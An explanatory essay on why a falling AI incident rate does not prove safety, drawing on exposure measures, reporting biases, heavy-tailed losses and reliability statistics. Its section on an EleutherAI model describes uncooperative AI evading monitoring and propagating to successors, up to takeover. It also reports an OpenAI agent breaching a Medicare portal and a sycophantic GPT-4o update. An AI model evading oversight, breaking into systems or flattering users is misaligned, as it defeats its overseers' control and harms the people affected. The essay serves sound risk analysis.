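| Users | Someone who tries a chatbot once counts as much as a heavy user | Existing users do more each day |
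| Messages | People add a lot of casual chat | One message can start hours of work by an agent |
| Tokens | Newer models use more tokens on the same question | More efficient models use fewer |
| Spending | Companies switch to dearer models | The price of each token falls |
| Agent hours | Agents spend longer on harmless work | Faster agents do more in each hour |

If a new model uses ten times as many tokens to answer the same questions, incidents per token fall by 90% even if it makes just as many mistakes. Trout and colleagues warn that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have inflated token counts in this way. Google's token total also includes the AI built into its search engine.

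The best unit of exposure depends on the harm. For bad advice from a chatbot on some topic, it would be the number of conversations in which people asked for advice on that topic. For agents that break into other people's computers, it might be the hours they spend working with network access. No series in the index measures those hours.

Self-driving cars have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile, but even their data are incomplete. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, collects crash reports on automated vehicles but not their mileage. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. California collects mileage from companies that test such cars. Abraham and colleagues combined that mileage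 with entries in the AI Incident Database and found 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly number of incidents was flat while the rate per mile drifted down, though the decline was not statistically significant. Some of the incidents happened outside California, so the mileage does not cover all of them.

### When the mix of uses changes

Even a well-chosen unit treats every use as equally risky. In this invented example, people use AI for both routine and high-stakes tasks:

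| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 90 million | 990 million |
| Incidents per million routine tasks | 1 | 1.2 |
| High-stakes tasks | 10 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million high-stakes tasks | 20 | 30 |
| All incidents | 290 | 1,488 |
| Overall rate per million tasks | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Routine tasks became 20% more dangerous and high-stakes tasks 50% more dangerous, and there were five times as many incidents. Yet the overall incident rate halved because routine tasks grew from 90% of all use to 99%, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

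The usual correction, standardisation, is to apply the second year's rates to the first year's mix:

(90 × 1.2 + 10 × 30) ÷ 100 ≈ 4.1 incidents per million tasks

So the same work had become about 41% more dangerous. The correction requires separate figures for each kind of task, but the series in Trout and colleagues' index do not distinguish a request for a recipe from an agent with access to medical records. The robotaxi company Waymo can make a similar correction because it knows where its cars drive. It adjusts the human crash rates it uses for comparison to match the areas its cars cover (Waymo, 2025).

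Nobody has measured how much of the 80% fall came from a changing mix of uses. ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues use. The newcomers probably used it for different things than the early adopters did.

### What never reaches the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Each filter removes a share of what is left, so small changes compound. If 80% of incidents pass each filter, about 26% reach the database. If 70% pass each filter, about 12% reach it, and the count falls by more than half even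 if the number of incidents stays the same.

Declining press interest may be one reason more incidents go unrecorded. As AI becomes routine, another chatbot blunder is less likely to make the news. Growing public attention to AI has the opposite effect, but Trout and colleagues suspect that, overall, the AI Incident Database is missing a growing share of incidents.

Some harms rarely make the news. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Sexualisation was the main harm to the child in 316 of them, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. They warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common harm. A fake nude image is a distinct event that can lead to a police investigation, while dependence on a chatbot develops in private. If harm shifted from fake images towards dependence, the recorded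 count could fall even if just as many children were hurt.

Companies often have the only evidence of a failure, and few want to publicise it. Some do not collect evidence. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to report them. A company could therefore lower its reported figures by monitoring its products less.

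Laws can force companies to disclose incidents, but the present ones cover little, as Mengesha and colleagues show:

- The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which go to national authorities, and the most capable general-purpose models, which go to the EU's AI Office. No authority has to combine or publish them, and the legal definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.
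- California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require public disclosure.

In May 2026 no other jurisdiction had a reporting requirement specific to AI. Even full compliance with these laws would therefore add little to the public databases.

### Incidents that come to light late

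In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anyone who counted June's incidents in August would have missed it. Records for the most recent months are the least complete, so a chart of recorded incidents tends to fall at the end.

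Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays with a method called nowcasting, which Abraham and colleagues apply to AI. They use past incidents to estimate what share reaches the database after a given delay, then scale up the recent counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a month's incidents are in the database three months later and almost all within a year. In September 2026, the database lists 20 incidents for June 2026 and 36 for June 2025, an apparent fall of 44%. Dividing the 20 by one half gives an estimate of 40 for June 2026, a rise of 11%.

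The delays vary greatly between kinds of incident. The average was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected the latest six months of figures for cars and the latest four for deepfakes. The method works only if delays stay roughly the same, and it cannot recover incidents that nobody ever reports. It would be hard to apply to agents inside AI companies, because there are few past cases and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of the worst.

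The choice of date can reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents in the database declined over time when they dated each one by its news reports, but increased by about 44% every three years when they used the date of the event. They think this rise probably reflects more cars on the road and better reporting, so it is not evidence that the cars became more dangerous either.

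### When the definition changes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. At first, a company operating self-driving cars had to report a crash if it caused any property damage at all. Under an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025, a minor crash counts only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- the damage is likely to exceed $1,000;
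- no other vehicle was involved;
- the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object.

If a human driver had rolled into a robotaxi waiting at a red light and left a $600 dent, the crash would have been in the figures on 15 June but not on 16 June. The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting, in which several companies reported the same crash.

Waymo expected the change to reduce the number of reported crashes but did not say by how much. It also stopped comparing its rate of property-damage crashes with human drivers', because no figures for human drivers use the same lopsided threshold.

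Older data show how much depends on the definition. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, before the amendment. They read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

| What counts as a crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Every record in the database | 1,692 |
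| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | About 160 |

A regulator that switched from the broadest definition to the narrowest would have cut its figures by about 90% without making any car safer. Figures for human drivers leave out many crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police, including about a third of those that caused injury.

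The amendment kept the requirement to report deaths, hospital treatment and airbag deployments, so Waymo expects its figures for these to remain comparable. Severe crashes are harder than dents to overlook or to exclude by changing a definition. An airbag deployment shows that a crash was serious regardless of who writes the report, but AI agents have no equivalent signal.

### Chatbots and self-harm: an attempt at a proper estimate

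Mengesha and colleagues think analysts should ask much narrower questions than whether AI incidents are falling. Each of their "monitoring questions" specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports;
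2. an estimate pieced together from partial sources;
3. a range suggested by experts;
4. no estimate at all, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. It places the harm on one of four trajectories, or classes it as "unclassifiable" if the evidence shows no clear trend.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
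|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example is conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. No source counts such conversations, so they had to combine partial sources.

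For exposure, they started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They assumed that this share held for every chatbot, and estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. For harm, they estimated from OpenAI's published test results that ChatGPT responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these rates to other chatbots too.

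| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times as high |

(The paper prints the last calculation upside down, as 3 ÷ 1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is right.)

This puts the harm on the "mitigating" trajectory, even though the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The resulting probabilities were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

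The falling rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The estimates of harm and exposure use the same user numbers, so an error in those numbers largely cancels out when harm is divided by exposure. That leaves the share of bad responses in tests that OpenAI described as covering "challenging" conversations. The estimate also assumes that companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, improved as much as ChatGPT did. The falling rate is therefore fairly good evidence that ChatGPT improved in late 2025, but much weaker evidence about other chatbots.

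On the same question, counts in the incident databases rose while the estimated rate fell by almost half. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025. The OECD's monitor had eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025, or one and three separate cases after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

The method gave the result "unclassifiable" for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported, so nobody knows the exposure, and the method could not show whether the rate was rising or falling. Cyberattacks are much closer to the dangers in the debate about a pause than chatbot conversations are.

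### Rising figures without rising danger

Each of these biases can also make the figures rise. A company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it. A new reporting law or a burst of press coverage can raise the count without any change in the technology.

A single administrative decision can make the figures fall. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that let people make shared conversations discoverable, and it removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues left them out. If they had included them, the 2024 figure would have been more than five times as high, and 2025 would have looked much better in comparison.

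In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The collisions it had to report to the state of California then fell almost to zero. Yet Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports, listed more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although the difference was not statistically significant.

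The two sources also matched poorly over the longer term. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between the database's monthly counts and California's was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it only to 0.20. The database had at most four self-driving incidents in any month, so some of the mismatch is noise, and yearly totals might match better. But self-driving is one of the few areas of AI in which researchers can check press-based counts against a mandatory record, and the monthly press-based counts were almost useless as a guide to that record.

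A changing mix of uses can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that in year three of the earlier example, people use AI for 900 million routine tasks, with 1 incident per million, and 100 million high-stakes tasks, with 25 per million. Both kinds of task have become safer since year two, but the overall rate rises from 1.5 to 3.4 incidents per million because people now use AI for ten times as many high-stakes tasks. A campaigner who cited that rise as a reason for a pause would make the same mistake as a company that cited the earlier fall as proof of safety.

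## Why is one falling rate not a model of the risk?

Suppose analysts removed every bias from the figures and found that AI incidents per task had halved. They would have a good estimate of one input to the calculation of total harm. A risk model is the whole calculation, including how much people use AI, what can go wrong, how often each thing goes wrong, how much damage it does, and how all of these are changing.

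Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? An incident rate gives part of the answer to the second question, and only for the kinds of incident that have already happened.

### Expected harm as a sum

The simplest risk model adds up the expected harm from every kind of incident:

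expected harm = sum, over all kinds of incident, of (exposure × frequency × severity)

Frequency is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and severity is the average harm from one incident. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula for AI insurance that multiplies exposure, frequency and severity, then adjusts the result for the type of system, the industry and the chance that many customers will claim at once.

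An overall incident rate merges all the frequencies into one number and ignores severity. This invented example shows how much that can matter:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Routine incidents | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of each | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss from routine incidents | $10 million | $5 million |
| Chance of a disaster that year | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a disaster | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
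| Expected loss from disasters | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total expected loss | $110 million | $205 million |

The number of incidents halves, but the expected loss rises by 86%. Preventing 5,000 routine incidents saves $5 million, but a rise in the chance of disaster from 1 to 1.05 in 10,000 would cancel that saving. Nobody could detect such a change in the incident record. Both years would almost certainly pass without a disaster, and observed losses would fall from $10 million to $5 million.

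The same arithmetic can also work in AI's favour. If routine incidents doubled to 20,000 but the chance of disaster halved, the expected loss would still fall from $110 million to $70 million.

The actual loss would be either $5 million or slightly more than $1 trillion, never the expected $205 million. As TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, an expected value doesn't show how much each scenario contributes. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. They prefer a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each level of damage, and Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly describes risk by the whole distribution of outcomes. On such a curve, year two has a lower chance than year one of exceeding small losses but a higher chance of exceeding enormous ones.

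### When a few losses outweigh all the others

When losses are heavy-tailed, very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to ignore when working out the average. Wealth follows the same pattern, so one billionaire can greatly raise the average wealth of a thousand people, whereas one very tall person barely changes their average height.

Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, give a working definition. For large enough values of x,

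chance that a loss exceeds x = k × x^(−α)

where k and α are positive constants. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI incidents cost between $1,000 and $1 trillion each and that α is 1. If we divide that range into nine bands, $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000 and so on, each band contributes equally to the expected loss. About 99.9% of incidents cost less than $1 million, but they account for only a third of the expected loss because they fall in three of the nine bands. If developers prevented half of these smaller incidents and none of the larger ones, the incident count would fall by almost 50% but the expected loss by only about 17%.

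Some real losses have tails about this heavy. Kousky and Cooke studied American flood insurance claims by county from 1980 to 2006, adjusted for income growth. Even when they combined claims from 50 randomly chosen counties, the extremes did not average out. For crop losses, combining ten counties was enough to thin the tail. Nobody has enough data on AI losses to say which pattern they follow. Trout and colleagues say only that the losses could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control the worst risks.

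Dividing by exposure can hide a heavy tail. Kousky and Cooke counted American deaths from natural disasters between 1995 and 2007 by county and found a very heavy tail. When they divided the deaths by each county's population, the heavy tail disappeared, because the highest death tolls came from disasters in crowded places. The rate per person is useful to a resident, but an emergency service has to prepare for the total. Similarly, a user can estimate from incidents per task how likely the next task is to go wrong, but a government considering a pause also needs to know how much could go wrong at once.

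### Whether the worst incidents are getting worse

Incidents became rarer relative to use, but Trout and colleagues see signs that the largest losses are growing. In their 2022 example, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in AI-generated search results that had allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

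These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Several are allegations, and Trout and colleagues chose them as illustrations instead of drawing them from a sample. The worst case also tends to get worse as the number of cases grows, even if individual incidents are no more dangerous. If α is 1, four times as many incidents make the largest one in a typical year about four times as costly. Their incident index nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so the worst incidents were likely to become more costly anyway.

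The better argument is that people now give more capable models more important work, where a failure does more harm. An agent that can move money or change software can do damage that a chatbot answering questions about refunds could not. Trout and colleagues cite experimental studies in which capability improved faster than reliability.

Indirect losses can raise the severity further. By the report's estimates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money. Direct loss of life and property made up little more than a third of that. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers spending less. Insurers also withdrew cover for terrorism, which grounded airlines and stopped construction projects.

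### Failures that strike many users at once

Suppose 1,000 companies each run their own AI system, and each system has a 1% chance per year of a failure costing $1 million. If the systems fail independently, there will be about ten failures a year, and the chance of more than 25 is below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose all the companies switch to one provider, whose model has a 1% chance per year of failing for everybody. The expected number of failures is still ten a year, and the expected loss is still $10 million. But on average, 99 years in 100 will have no failures, and one will have 1,000.

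The sum gives the same answer for both arrangements. After the switch, the incident record would probably improve, from about ten failures a year to none, even though the companies would have exposed themselves to a much larger disaster. The expected loss may also be higher. A hospital whose system fails can send patients to the hospital next door only if that hospital's system still works. Severity then depends on how many systems fail together, so a single average is no longer enough to describe it.

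Failures can be dangerous together without sharing a single cause. Kousky and Cooke found that wind and flood claims in Florida tended to be high together, because a severe hurricane causes both. They also warn about correlations too small to notice between any two risks. Among 1,000 equal risks, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair makes the variance of the total loss about 11 times as large as it would be if the risks were uncorrelated.

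AI incidents have several possible shared causes. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that it was reinforcing some users' delusions, and reversed the change a week later. Researchers also found that every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software had a flaw that could have leaked customers' data.

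So far, these dependencies have not produced a major loss. Providers offer several models with different weaknesses, most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider, and companies can patch flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues think the risk of simultaneous losses is currently low, or that insurers can manage it by excluding such losses from their policies, but they expect this to change quickly as businesses rely more on AI. A backup would help little against an attack that worked on every provider's models. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, though only as proofs of concept.

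Large groups of agents could fail in ways that no single agent would, for example by copying each other's mistakes. The report estimates that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

### New abilities change what can go wrong

The sum assumes that the list of possible incidents stays the same while someone measures it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said no, and every earlier trip to the mailbox would have supported that answer.

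According to Trout and colleagues, the length of coding tasks that AI agents can finish without help doubles roughly every four months, or increases about eightfold in a year. An annual incident rate therefore averages over systems with very different abilities. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers cannot rely on past losses alone and should also test the system they are about to insure.

A new ability can change the risk even if the model works as intended. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This made large automated cyberattacks more plausible, and no earlier rate of chatbot errors could have measured that danger. The same ability helped defenders. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos to ship 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025.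 We need a model that includes both attack and defence to tell which effect is larger.

### When one generation of AI builds the next

Feedback is harder still to include in the sum, because failures in one year can change how often failures happen the next. If AI systems help build their successors, they may pass on their faults or help remove them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of these opposing effects in 2026.

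It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to give successors the same tendency. All the rest is cooperative. The division applies to tasks, so one system can contribute to both pools. Five processes then change their sizes:

- *Leakage.* Human developers and cooperative AI produce some uncooperative AI by accident. The central estimate is about 6% of what they produce.
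- *Propagation.* Each pool reproduces itself, and the central assumption is that both do so equally well.
- *Detection.* Humans and cooperative AI build monitoring tools, which are assumed to cover half of all misbehaviour today.
- *Repair.* Developers fix the problems they have detected. At present, fixes cover an estimated 28% of all misbehaviour.
- *Evasion.* Systems become harder to observe as they grow more complex, and uncooperative AI finds ways to hide. One unit of uncooperative labour is assumed to produce twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring.

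The central equation is simple:

new uncooperative labour = (1 − repaired share) × (leakage + propagation)

At the start, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative, and humans do five times as much development work as AI. If AI labour counts as 1, leakage is 0.062 × 5 = 0.31 from humans and 0.062 × 0.95 ≈ 0.06 from cooperative AI, and propagation adds 0.05. These total 0.42, and 0.72 × 0.42 ≈ 0.30 is left after repair. That is about 5% of all new production, so the uncooperative share stays roughly level.

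Once the human contribution is negligible, the same calculation gives 0.72 × (0.06 + 0.05) ≈ 0.08, or about 8% of new production. Propagation now makes up a larger part of the total, although neither leakage nor propagation has become worse. The uncooperative pool starts to grow, and a larger pool propagates and hides more. If repair still covered 28% of misbehaviour, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16%, but evasion cuts repair to about 19%, so the uncooperative share settles at about 25%.

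EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, though it calls this line somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses it about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, if AI labour keeps doubling every five months. Modest changes to the assumptions lead to very different results:

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | Just under 10% |
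| Uncooperative AI propagates about 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Repair six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Repair at almost unlimited speed | About 8% |
| Repair slower than the central estimate | Complete takeover |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates | About 1.5% |

Even very fast repair has a limited effect because developers can fix only what they have detected. Changing only the human inputs, such as how much leakage human developers cause, makes no difference in the long run.

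The model measures time by growth in AI labour instead of by the calendar, so changing the pace of development alone doesn't change the outcome. A slowdown or pause helps only if people use the extra time to do more monitoring and repair for each doubling of AI labour.

### Good and bad paths that look alike

As with incident databases, the observed rate of misbehaviour depends partly on how much of it people detect. If the true rate rises from 5% to 6% while the share detected falls from 50% to 40%, the observed rate falls from 2.5% to 2.4%.

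EleutherAI tested how often the observed rate would mislead. It ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain parameters, and 35% of these simulated worlds stayed below the 10% line. It then checked the observed rate at the point where AI labour equals human labour. Among worlds where this rate was no higher than today's, 60% stayed below the line, compared with 29% of those where it was higher. When AI labour was five times human labour, the figures were 79% and 22%.

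A low observed rate is therefore good news, but four in ten of the worlds that passed the first check still ended badly. Every good path in the sample had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of its own indefinitely. EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety". Two percentage points is a wide margin when today's observed rate is about 2.5%, and developers might be able to distinguish some of these pairs with more precise measurement. But they would also need to know the detection rate, which they now estimate only from indirect evidence.

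An alarming rate is more informative than a reassuring one. Many bad paths have no similar good path, and about a third of all the simulated paths were already more than a percentage point away from every good one when AI labour matched human labour. An observed rate of 20% would also be conclusive grounds for alarm, because the true rate can't be lower than the observed rate.

### Where the model is weak

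Several of the most important numbers have little evidence behind them. The starting share of 5% is an observed rate of 2.5% divided by a detection rate of 50%. The observed rate combines OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary use with Google DeepMind's simulated sabotage tests, and neither measures what happens in real AI development. EleutherAI based the detection rate on artificial monitoring experiments and figures from cybersecurity. It also had no strong reason to give evasion an advantage of two instead of ten.

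EleutherAI also assumed in the model that all of today's misbehaviour could propagate, although almost none can. This was a crude allowance for the fact that it expects more misbehaviour to be able to propagate in future. If only a tenth ever propagates, most of the danger disappears, as the 1.5% result shows.

Other simplifications make the future look too safe. The model holds leakage and propagation constant, but a real system might occasionally discover a much better way to spread its traits. When EleutherAI let these parameters vary over time, the proportion of worlds that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%. The model also assumes that nobody responds to bad news by spending more on safety, which makes the future look too dangerous. The equations are least reliable above the 10% line, where a large uncooperative pool might start to fight the cooperative one openly. The distinction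 between 25% and complete takeover therefore means little.

One prediction of the equations has some support, because newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour than earlier audits found in the same models. But we would expect this under almost any account in which auditing tools improve, so it does little to confirm the rest of the equations.

### An uncertain model against a measured rate

A sceptic could reasonably prefer the falling rate because it has at least been measured. EleutherAI's answer ranges from 1.5% to complete takeover, depending on parameters that nobody has measured. Every uncertain parameter also gives the modeller another chance to get the answer they expected.

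That is a good reason not to use 25% as a forecast, and EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept. Its plain-language guide to the model, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, defends simple models on the grounds that they work for epidemics and bank stress tests. The comparison is only partly convincing, because epidemiologists can check their models against many past epidemics, but nobody has observed a loss of control over AI.

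But anyone who concludes from a falling rate alone that deployment is safe is still making assumptions about the uncertain parameters: that severity is not rising much, that failures will not happen together, that new models will not fail in new ways, and that misbehaviour will not spread between generations. In the trillion-dollar example, expected losses fell only if the chance of disaster rose by less than 5%, which is a very precise assumption about something nobody has measured.

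Giving a range is more honest. Suppose the chance of disaster in year two is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $6 million and about $1 billion. Halving routine incidents is a real improvement at the bottom of the range, where they make up most of the expected loss, but it hardly matters at the top, where they make up about 0.5%. The range is useless as a forecast, but it shows that evidence about the disaster would be worth far more than another year of data on routine incidents.

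For some uses of AI, one rate is almost enough to describe the risk. If a shop's chatbot can only answer questions about deliveries, its mistakes are frequent, cost little and can do only limited harm, and the shop can count them. The case for a pause concerns general-purpose models, whose worst failures are not limited in these ways.

No list of scenarios will ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of a study of nuclear reactors, but denied that it was a reason not to build reactors, because any alternative also has consequences that nobody has thought of. A pause on advanced AI has such consequences too. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" row to the list and estimating its probability, as for every other row. The fact that nothing in that row has happened yet is always available as evidence for the estimate.

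## How much can a good record prove, even with perfect data?

Suppose a database recorded every AI incident and contained no catastrophes. That record would put an upper limit on how often catastrophes happen, but the limit could be much too high to reassure anyone. It would also apply only to systems and uses like those that produced the record.

### The rule of three

An AI system completes n tasks. Each has the same chance p of a serious failure, and the tasks are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, a clean record rules out any p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore the value of p at which

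(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The rule also works backwards, from a target to the experience needed to support it:

| Target failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Time at a million tasks a day |
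|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8 years |

If the record contains one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the one-in-a-billion target takes 4.7 billion tasks.

The largest AI companies could collect this much experience for everyday harms. If each user had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would pass 3 billion conversations in less than a month. But a system that does a billion tasks a day would still average one failure a day at a rate of one in a billion. The formula also does not account for how severe each failure is, which matters most when losses are heavy-tailed.

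Sometimes the right thing to count is models or years rather than tasks. If we want to know whether a newly trained model will escape its developer's control, each new model is one trial. Ten models without an escape would rule out only a chance above 26% for each model. Similarly, the four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's launch rule out only a yearly chance above 53%. Both figures come from the exact formula because there are so few trials. Hardly anyone thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe was near 53%, but their reasons have to come from something other than the record.

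### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They worked out how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once:

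| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One closely resembles the falling-rate argument. Testers fix bugs as they appear, watch the failure rate fall, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure per billion hours once testers had removed about 17 bugs. But finding the last of those bugs would take about 22 billion tests on average, or 42 years at 1,000 tests a minute. For the other five programs in the experiment, it would take 19 to 66 years.

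Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be.

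The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testers could find the actual chance only by measuring how often two versions fail together, which is as hard as testing the whole system. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that voting helped, but much less than independence would imply. One reason is that inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others.

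Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation for driverless cars. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Most other questions need far more driving:

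| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

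The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety through test driving alone and would need other kinds of evidence.

Peter Bishop, a software safety engineer, objected that testers could count crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), he pointed out that driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from becoming fatal. If testers counted crashes, a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This works if crashes turn into deaths about as often as they do with human drivers. With AI agents, nobody knows what share of minor failures would turn into catastrophes, so the rate of minor failures can't be used to estimate the rate of catastrophes.

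By September 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles and, by the company's estimate, had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). That is ample mileage for judging injuries. For deaths, though, the 275-million-mile test allows no fatal crashes and assumes that the car never changes.

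### A new model starts a new record

The formula assumes independent trials, an unchanged system and unchanged conditions of use, and AI deployment violates all three. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended RAND's conclusion but stressed that it depends on the car and the way people use it staying the same.

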